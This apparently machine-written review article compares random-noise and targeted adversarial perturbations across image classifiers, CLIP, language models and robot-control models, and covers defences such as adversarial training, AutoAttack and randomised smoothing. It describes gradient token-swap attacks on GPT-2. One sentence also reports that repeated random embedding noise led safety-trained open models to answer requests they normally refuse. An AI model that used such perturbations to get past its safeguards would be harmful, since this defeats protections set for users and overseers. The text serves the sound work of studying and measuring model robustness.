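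Some of the disturbance comes from the tokens alone. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, left every character of the prompt unchanged but split the text into different tokens, for example "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". In OLMo-2-7B, the different splits scattered the internal vector at the end of the prompt and shifted its average. The average shift shrank during training in every layer they report except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The growth in the last layer may be a matter of scale, because that layer's vector differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step. Trained models thus absorb part of this change, as they do with noise added to internal vectors, but some of it still reaches the output.

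*How Perturbations Propagate* compares several random edits with a gradient attack. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages in six ways, from typos to shuffled words, and tracked the effects through GPT-2's layers. Character changes and typos left the internal vectors least similar to the originals, while shuffling words left them relatively similar. Part of this difference is an artefact of the measurement, because typos change the number of tokens, so the researchers were comparing positions that no longer matched.

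Their comparison of random and targeted token swaps avoids that problem because both kinds of swap changed the same positions. At each position, the attack used the gradient to list 50 promising replacements and kept the one that raised the model's prediction error most, while the control used a random token. The table shows the results for GPT-2. Output change is the share of the generated text that someone would have to edit to recover the original.

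| Tokens selected for swapping | Prediction error, random | Prediction error, attack | Output change, random | Output change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Random swaps increased prediction error by more than 60% as much as the attack did, and their effect on the output was even closer to the attack's. The attack also did more damage than random swaps in three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, by similar margins. These gaps between random and targeted changes are much smaller than the one Malik and colleagues found for CLIP, where even noise much larger than the attack did far less damage.

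The attack may have been weak, however, because it went through randomly chosen positions one at a time, while a stronger attack would also choose where to make the swaps. The prediction error also seems to include the swapped tokens themselves, which are hard to predict even when chosen at random. Even so, replacing a whole token is such a large change that a random replacement does much of the harm a targeted one does.

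### Camera shifts and other structured changes

Images can also change in random but highly structured ways. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left shifts every edge together, which can change the pixel values more than visible noise does. Wani and colleagues found that rotating images changed 12.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, about twice the rate for shifting them.

The effects can be much larger in robot control. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In simulation, they varied the camera, the robot arm's starting position and other conditions without using information about the models. On average, the models completed 90.6% of tasks under the original conditions, 50.8% with image distortions such as blur, 30.5% with a different starting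 position and 28.5% with a different camera view. A model that tolerates distorted images may still fail when the camera moves. For example, π0 completed 94.2% of tasks under the original conditions, 79.4% with distorted images and 15.8% with a different camera view.

Some of these changes were large. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Even a person would have to work out the layout again when viewing the scene from 75 degrees to the side.

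Fei and colleagues further trained one model on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions. Many of the camera failures thus came from a lack of variety in training, which is a different problem from having a decision boundary close to almost every input.

### Failures that appear only after many draws

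A failure that is rare in any one draw can become likely over many. If each random change has a probability p of making the model fail, the probability of at least one failure in k independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a random change causes a failure 1% of the time, 200 independent draws will include at least one failure 87% of the time. Wani and colleagues saw the same effect with images. A single shift changed 6.2% of answers, but 16.8% of images had an answer that changed under at least one of the shifts they tried. That share rose to 37.6% when they counted all their alterations, although some of these added text naming an answer to the image.

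*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to rewordings. A language model rewrote each benchmark problem in many ways, and a second model discarded versions that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in both the original and every accepted rewording. If each of 20 rewordings independently had just a 4.4% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one, the drop would be about as large.

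Requiring success on every version also magnifies errors in the test. If 3% of the rewordings accidentally changed the correct answer, even a perfect model would fail at least one of 20 versions for 46% of the problems. Thakur and colleagues did not check their language-model judge against human judgments. When they used other models to write, check and score the rewordings, the share of problems on which a correct answer became wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, averaged over eight models and three benchmarks. The effect remained large, but its exact size depends on the test.

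Trying more random variations of a prompt turns up successes as well as failures. Phi-4 solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, and Jain and colleagues found that splitting a prompt into different tokens sometimes led to correct solutions that the model had missed with the usual tokens.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that repeated random noise has also led safety-trained open models to answer requests they normally refuse.

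More draws help little when the chance of failure is tiny. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Sutton and colleagues, 2,000 draws per image at twice the attack's length almost never produced a failure. When repeated draws do produce failures, the distinction between random and targeted changes is less clear, because each draw is random, but someone who tries hundreds and keeps the one that made the model fail has used the model's answers to choose it.

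## Where the explanations conflict and which tests separate them

The explanations for the asymmetry conflict on three points. According to the √d law, the asymmetry is a property of any classifier with many inputs, while the work on activation plateaus attributes noise resistance to training. Some researchers treat failure under noise and vulnerability to small targeted perturbations as the same weakness, while others warn that noise tests miss vulnerability to attacks. If noise and attacks expose the same weakness, training on noise should protect a model against attacks, but it gives only modest protection.

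Geometry and training seem to explain different parts of the asymmetry. Both views of noise tests follow from the same formula, which also helps explain why noise training falls short.

### Geometry or training

According to the √d law, random noise must be about 388 times as long as the shortest successful attack to cause an error on a 224-by-224 colour image, and 64 times as long for a single token embedding with 4,096 dimensions. The law applies to any model with a nearly flat decision boundary, trained or not. If training causes the gap instead, the ratio should depend on what the model has learned. Three experiments could distinguish these explanations.

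| Experiment | Prediction from geometry | Prediction from training |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the trained weights with random ones | The ratio stays near √d | Plateaus disappear, so the model absorbs less noise |
| Increase the number of input values | The ratio grows with √d | The ratio depends on what the model learns from the extra detail |
| Match the noise to the covariance of real vectors | The ratio shrinks, and meaningful directions lose their advantage | Meaningful directions keep an advantage over the matched noise |

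#### Untrained models

In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, language models with random weights responded almost in proportion to the size of a change in their activations, and plateaus appeared only with training. This supports the view that models learn to absorb noise. It is not evidence against the √d law, which assumes a proportional response, because the experiments didn't test that law. The researchers moved activations towards other texts rather than along a gradient.

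The asymmetry in an untrained model also depends on which output the experimenter measures. Near a given input, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each input value. A change of length 1 moves the output by at most σ, the largest singular value of J. A random change of length 1 typically moves it by F/√d, where F is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. The attacker's advantage is therefore

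√d · σ / F

For a single score, J has one row, so σ equals F and the advantage is √d. The advantage can be far smaller for a vector of outputs. For example, if J were a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1, σ would be about 128 and F about 4,096, so the advantage would be only about 2.

An untrained transformer could thus show a ratio of 64 in the gap between two token scores and almost no asymmetry in its final activation. For tiny changes, the ratio for a single score is √d by construction, so a useful experiment must use changes large enough to alter the answer. Repeating the experiment on checkpoints from one model's training would show whether training moves the ratio away from 64.

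In the ResNet-50 that Shamir and colleagues studied, the boundary was already near the test images before training began, so training may not be what brings it close.

#### Growing dimension

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the number of input values while keeping the pictures the same. They shrank images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and trained a separate network at each resolution. They attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three kinds of defence. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

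The table shows some of their results for food photographs, converted to the typical change per value (root mean square) and the L2 length of the whole change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0037 | 0.0013 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks | 0.0178 | 0.0075 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
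| CLIP encoder with a small classifier | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| CLIP encoder with a small classifier, trained on attacks | 0.0026 | 0.0012 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as the dimension grows. This is true per pixel value, where the necessary change shrank by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 in these four rows. (For CLIP at 400 pixels, the change is a fifth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so saving the picture could destroy the attack.) But the L2 length of the whole change grew by a similar factor, so the boundary moved further away in absolute terms.

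If the boundary is flat, random noise causes errors 16% of the time when its standard deviation per value equals the L2 distance to the boundary. The networks for larger images should therefore tolerate more than twice as much noise per pixel as those for smaller images, even though an attack less than half as large per pixel is enough to fool them. The study had no random-noise control, so it cannot confirm this prediction.

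Its results for CLIP are also hard to attribute to dimension. The CLIP encoder takes only 224-by-224 images, so the researchers resized every picture first. The network always received 150,528 values, whatever the original resolution.

Larger pictures also contain finer detail, and a network can learn to rely on it. Resolution had the strongest effect when the task was to identify which image generator had made a picture, which probably depends on faint traces. On this task, the mean squared change needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 fell about 130-fold as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, so the L2 length of the change also fell, by almost half. The √d law doesn't explain why the boundary would move closer, but reliance on fragile learned cues would.

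Some theorists make a stronger geometric claim, that high dimension makes attacks inevitable for any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about images with n values between 0 and 1. The share of a class that the model classifies correctly and that has no successful attack with a mean squared change of γ is at most

U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space. If U stays fixed as n grows, this share shrinks to almost nothing.

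In real images, U grows with n. The researchers estimated the volume of a box that contains each class and wrote it as exp(−λn). For vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96 pixels. U must then be at least exp(λn), so the theorem can explain an attack only when γ exceeds about λ/π. At 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the full brightness range. Actual attacks had a γ between roughly 0.000001 and 0.0001. The estimate of λ is rough, because the researchers had to create at least 30,000 altered images per class to calculate a volume. But it would have to be thousands of times too high for the theorem to explain these attacks.

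#### Matched baselines

Tests with matched baselines only partly support the geometric explanation. Lee and Heimersheim found that random vectors with the same covariance as real activations affected GPT-2 almost as much as differences between real activations did, as geometry predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found a small extra effect for directions that represent concepts, which geometry alone does not explain.

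Matching also depends on where the experimenter adds the noise. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, compared noise on pixels with noise on the patch vectors of a vision transformer. If P is the matrix that turns pixels into patch vectors, pixel noise with variance s² reaches the first transformer layer with covariance s²PPᵀ, so noise that is even across pixels becomes stronger in some directions than in others. With pixel noise, they measured 8.4 times as much variance in the strongest direction as in the weakest, compared with 1.15 times when they added noise directly to the patch vectors.

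#### Ratios in transformers

In a rough comparison of two studies, CLIP kept most of its correct answers under noise with an L2 length about 90 times that of attacks that usually fooled a CLIP-based classifier. The noise that Malik and colleagues added to 224-by-224 images had a length of about 42 before clipping, and it removed about 14% of CLIP's correct answers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built a classifier on a CLIP encoder for 256-by-256 food photographs. Attacks with a length of at most 0.47 fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

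The flat-boundary calculation fits these numbers fairly well. A 14% failure rate at this noise level implies a boundary about 0.12 away, and the attack needed on a typical food photograph must be shorter than 0.47. But the studies used different images and final classifiers, so this comparison shows only that a ratio in the hundreds is plausible.

For language models, the nearest comparison is the 70-fold range of effects between directions in Gemma-2-9B. Because that range is in KL divergence, it corresponds to a factor of about 8 in perturbation length, compared with 60 from the √d law. These figures do not conflict, because the researchers did not choose most of their directions by attacking the model.

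### Failure under noise and closeness to an attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that failure under noise and closeness to a successful attack are the same weakness. They start with a flat decision boundary.

Take an input at distance r from the boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is also normal with standard deviation s. The answer changes when this part exceeds r, which gives

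error = Φ(−r/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

r = −s · Φ⁻¹(error)

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the decision boundary is about 0.23 away from the image. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise has a length of about 39, or 167 times that distance. A low error rate under heavy noise therefore implies that an almost invisible attack exists.

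#### Why sampling can still miss the danger

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a poor way to detect attacks. The same formula supports this conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite of the previous one. The table shows how often noise would change the model's answer for an input at distance r from a flat boundary.

| Length of noise | CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 values | 224-by-224 image, 150,528 values |
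|---|---|---|
| 10 times r | 1 in 70 million | practically never |
| 24 times r | 1% | practically never |
| 55 times r | 16% | 1 in a trillion |
| 167 times r | 37% | 1% |
| 388 times r | 44% | 16% |

Ford and colleagues increased the noise until 1% of the noisy copies failed, then calculated the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues kept their noise within ten times the attack's length, where failures should be extremely rare. Both conclusions can be right because noise reveals a nearby boundary only when it is many times longer than the attack.

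Sutton and colleagues give enough detail about two CIFAR-10 pictures to compare the formula with an attack. For a picture of a cat, noise with a length of 19.4 changed the answer in 83 of 2,000 draws, which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.61. Their attack needed a length of 1.94. For an aeroplane, noise with a length of 3.92 changed the answer in 4 of 2,000 draws, which implies a distance of 0.20, while the attack needed 0.39. For both pictures, the formula put the boundary closer than the attack did. The attack may have missed a shorter route, or the boundary may curve towards the image.

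#### How well the formula fits

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noise and one trained on attacks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network trained on attacks deviated most, and its boundary was further away than the formula predicted from its errors under noise.

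One of their examples shows both where the formula works and where it is limited. At s = 0.08, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the poodle region 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label reached it at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found a region labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away. If that region's boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would fall inside the region. If far fewer did, the region must be small or its boundary must curve away.

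For noisy images, part of the link between the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error holds without any assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 1% errors at s = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image and found that five models were about as robust on these copies as their error rates under noise allowed.

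However, the theorem does not cover the clean image. A model might misread every heavily noisy image and still make no errors near the clean one. The converse of the theorem also fails, because a tiny region of errors next to the clean image could expose it to attack even if noise almost never landed there.

A network can withstand small targeted changes yet handle random noise worse than an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on attacks, and it withstood small changes well. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With noise that turns random pixels black, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The network trained on attacks appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes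 small changes but not large ones.

The link has still been useful for exposing weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

Ilyas and colleagues object that this work leaves the main cause unexplained. If a classifier fails on a certain share of noisy images, geometry explains why an attack succeeds nearby, but not why the classifier fails on that share. Removing ordinary mistakes would not necessarily prevent attacks. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result in which some attacks succeed even against a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs, because the classes are close together.

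### Training on noise and training on attacks

If noise errors and attacks reveal the same boundary, removing the errors should push the boundary away. The flat-boundary formula suggests how far. Once r reaches about three times s, only about 0.1% of noisy copies are wrong, and training encounters few errors to correct. At s = 0.1, that happens at a distance of 0.3, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of 1.7. Protecting against that attack in the same way would take noise with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, which would bury the picture. (Training can also widen the margin on copies that the model already classifies correctly, so this is only a rough guide.)

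Training on noisy images doesn't easily remove errors even on the same kind of noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They trained and tested another network at 0.1, and for about 40% of test images it misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. By the formula, each of those images has a misclassified point within a distance of about 0.31.

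#### Noise training in small image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues trained their two-class networks with fresh noise on every image. The table averages their test results over the nine pairs of classes with consecutive CIFAR-10 labels. An image counts as attackable if an attack of L2 length up to 5 changed a correct answer.

| Uniform noise in training | Accuracy on clean images | Attackable images | Average length of attack |
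|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to ±0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Up to ±1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Noise training did not reduce the share of attackable images, and the heaviest noise lowered accuracy by nine points. The average attack became shorter with light noise and slightly longer with the heaviest noise. Sutton and colleagues point out that the increase may come from selection, because the less accurate networks already misclassified many of the images nearest the boundary, and the average excludes those.

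However, a network could become considerably more robust without much change in the share of attackable images, because a perturbation of length 5 is almost three times as long as a budget of 8/255 allows. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise did increase the distance to the nearest error, though less than training on attacks did. The two teams used different networks, noise and attacks, which may explain the disagreement.

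#### Noise at test time

Adding noise only when the model is in use protects it even less. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared random noise with compression and other ways of disturbing an input. Against attackers who did not expect a defence, each method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The strength of the disturbance mattered much more than its type, as Malik and colleagues later found for CLIP.

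An attacker who anticipated a disturbance could defeat these defences. Attacks designed to survive one kind of noise cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 3% and 47%, depending on the defence, after a single round of adjustment. With unlimited rounds, accuracy fell to zero.

Noise gave more protection when it was added before every convolutional layer, and in training as well as at test time. Part of that gain may come from making the attacker's gradients unreliable. When Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged the gradient over ten random draws, the attack lowered accuracy by about another 10%. They also tested a network that compresses the signal in every layer, and it withstood Gaussian noise but not gradient attacks.

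#### Noise training in language models and vision encoders

Recent noise training mostly aims at better performance on ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues mix Gaussian noise into the patch vectors while fine-tuning an image encoder:

Z′ = √α · Z + √(1−α) · η

Z is the set of patch vectors, η is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and α sets the balance between them. On clean ImageNet photographs, CLIP's accuracy rose from 83.05% to 84.37%. Standard methods of altering training images alone raised it to 84.10%, so the noise added 0.27 points. Choi and colleagues' evidence of robustness is that the model's attention stays on the right object under very heavy noise. Under the √d law, a model could pass this test even if its decision boundary were very close to its inputs.

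*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the internal vectors of selected layers in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and penalises the model when two noisy runs on the same text give different predictions. Mistral-7B's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 44.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 45.8 with the best noise setting, and Qwen-0.5B's score on the exam MMLU-Pro rose from 17.4 to 18.8. These gains are small, and the researchers picked them from many combinations of layer and noise level, so chance could explain some of them. Benchmark scores also don't measure the distance to the boundary.

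Penalizing instability could be more direct than using noise. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty that grows sharply as an attention layer approaches a point where small changes have unstable effects. The paper reports that adding this penalty to ordinary training makes language models more robust to input perturbations without lowering accuracy.

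#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with attacks computed against the current version of the model, so the model keeps training on errors that noise would almost never cause. This fits a comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on gradient-sign changes protected a network far better than training on random changes of the same size.

Training on attacks also helps against many random changes. Ford and colleagues measured average accuracy on a benchmark of common image corruptions for CIFAR-10. It was 76.3% for an ordinary network, 80.9% for one trained on attacks and 81.2% for one trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. But both methods lowered accuracy on some corruptions, so neither produced general robustness. With the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after training on attacks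 and 19.4% after training on noise.

For CLIP-type encoders, the benefit of adversarial training varied with the task. On the food photographs, training made the attack needed to fool ResNet-50 about five times as long, but the attack needed for the CLIP-based classifier only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. When the task was to identify the image generator, the attack on the CLIP-based classifier became 4.4 times as long, a larger gain than for ResNet-50. The CLIP encoder was frozen, so training could apparently adjust only the small classifier on top. Training can make that classifier stop relying on fragile features when more robust ones are available, but it cannot make the encoder's features less sensitive to the pixels.

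## What noise tests and attack tests can each establish

A noise test can estimate how often a model fails under one kind of noise. A successful attack proves that some change within the perturbation budget makes the model fail on a particular input. Neither test can prove that no such change exists. Randomised smoothing can, but only for small changes, and only if the model answers by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

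### How many draws a noise test needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of random draws. The chance that N independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After N random draws without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Sutton and colleagues made 2,000 draws per image at each noise level, so an image with no failures at a given level could still have a failure rate of up to 0.15%. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000, 2,000 draws would include a failure only 6% of the time, and 100,000 draws would include one 95% of the time. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would require about 100 failures, or 3.3 million draws.

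Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. They argue that testing with attacks is therefore useful even when nobody wants to harm the system, because if a capable attacker cannot make it fail, random events are unlikely to.

The 3/N limit applies only to the inputs and the noise in the test. If the draws are spread over many images, the test measures an average failure rate, which can hide a few very fragile images. If one image in 1,000 failed under every draw, a test with one draw on each of 2,000 randomly chosen images would still show no failures 14% of the time.

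### Probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistic robustness* is a formal version of what a noise test measures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as the proportion of random perturbations that leave the model's output unchanged. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the approach to Webb and colleagues and defines failure through a margin s(x), the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right one. The model fails when s(x) is zero or more, so

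probabilistic robustness = 1 − P(s(X) ≥ 0)

where X is the input with random noise added.

Another version, in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), requires that at most a share κ (the tolerance) of the points within the budget produce a wrong answer. A finite sample cannot verify this with certainty, so an evaluator has to state the result with a confidence level, as in the 3/N rule.

Robustness can be much easier to achieve if a few failures are allowed. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), worst-case robustness can lower ordinary accuracy and require an arbitrarily large number of training examples. But for some classes of problems, probabilistic robustness, which allows some failures, needs no more examples than ordinary learning and barely lowers accuracy, even when the allowed failure rate is tiny.

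But an attacker looks for the failures that a noise test tolerates. In the two-ball example by Sutton and colleagues, nearly every input could be attacked successfully, while at most about 3 in 100,000 random changes of the same size caused an error. At least 96% of those inputs would pass a noise test that allows errors on up to 0.1% of random changes.

The result of a noise test also depends on the noise distribution, which evaluators often have to guess. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown, and *PRBench* (2025) offers a standard benchmark for image classifiers and similar models.

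Webb and colleagues estimated very low failure rates with *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which Parulekar and Liu (2026) later adapted to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The evaluator starts with a set of random draws and discards those furthest from causing an error. The evaluator then copies the survivors, moves each copy at random without letting it fall back below the cut-off, and repeats this with a stricter cut-off. Multiplying together the share of draws that survives each stage gives the failure rate. If half the draws survive each stage, 30 stages reach a rate of about one in a billion. With 1,000 draws and ten moves per stage, this takes about 300,000 runs of the model. Plain sampling would need 3 billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

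### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

Evaluators have often judged a model robust because their attack searched poorly for its errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*. Such defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, but the model still makes errors on nearby inputs. Researchers later tested for obfuscation by checking for five common signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can rely on obfuscation without displaying all five.

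Gradient-based attacks can also fail when nobody has tried to hide the gradients. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two weaknesses in projected gradient descent: its fixed step size and the error it usually maximises. That error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of this error is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it can push p close enough to 1 to disable the attack.

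Croce and Hein therefore built an attack that adjusts its own step size, and gave it another quantity to maximise:

−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the right answer, z_w is the highest score of a wrong answer, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio.

They combined two versions of this attack with two existing attacks to make *AutoAttack*. One version maximises −log p and the other maximises a variant of the ratio. The existing attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The table shows the per cent accuracy of three defended CIFAR-10 networks by Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues, with a budget of about 8/255.

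| Network | No attack | −log p | Ratio | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Other attacks succeeded against Pang's network on every image, but an evaluator who used only the −log p attack would have judged it the most robust of the three. On Xiao's network, the attack that used no gradients was the most effective, which strongly suggests that the gradients were misleading.

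Croce and Hein tested 49 defended networks in this way. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

AutoAttack became the standard for scoring image classifiers, and Salvatore and colleagues still used it in 2026. An AutoAttack score is an upper limit on worst-case robustness, so the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known accuracy under attack next to it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

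A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower limit on worst-case accuracy. One network that classifies handwritten digits kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. Such proofs are rarely feasible for large networks.

When no proof is available, simple checks can reveal a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that allowing larger perturbations always makes the attack succeed on more inputs, that many small steps work better than a single step, that doubling the number of steps no longer helps, and that allowing almost unlimited perturbations reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing. The attacks by Fox and colleagues on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision look weak by these standards.

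### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise to obtain a guarantee against attacks. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives its most common answer A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B, no change with an L2 length below

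R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With only two answers, this simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-answer formula is the same as the flat-boundary relation between noise errors and distance, but it holds for a boundary of any shape. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p_A under the noise, the easiest to overturn has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. For that classifier, an attack of length δ lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well.

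Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the classifier returns the right answer for 99% of noisy copies. The guaranteed radius is then 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise has a length of about 194, and a gradient-sign attack at 8/255 has a length of 12.2. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the image, would move each pixel value by less than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

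The guarantee covers only the majority vote. The original classifier may still fail under a tiny attack on a single clean image.

Larger radii quickly require many more runs because p_A can only be estimated. If all n noisy copies produce the same answer, the evaluator can conclude with confidence 1 − α that p_A is at least α^(1/n), which is the rule behind 3/N. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies guarantee a radius of about 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. Splitting might need fewer runs, but Cohen and colleagues avoided it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee of this kind.

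They used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They also trained the underlying networks on noisy images. The version they chose for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of photographs correctly and guaranteed the right answer for 49%. For a radius of 3, which requires heavier noise, these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

#### Applying smoothing to text generation

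Zhou and colleagues point out that smoothing needs many runs per prompt, applies mainly to classification, and is no more accurate than the model is on noisy input. If a language model writes 500 tokens per reply, certifying a single prompt with 100,000 runs would require generating 50 million tokens.

A majority vote also has no obvious meaning for long replies, because two runs rarely produce the same text. An evaluator can instead take the vote on a property of the reply, such as whether the model refused, but the guarantee then covers only that property. If the noise is added to the token embeddings, the radius may also be too small to include any other text. Some versions for language models hide random words in the prompt instead of adding Gaussian noise.

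### Estimating rare outputs of language models

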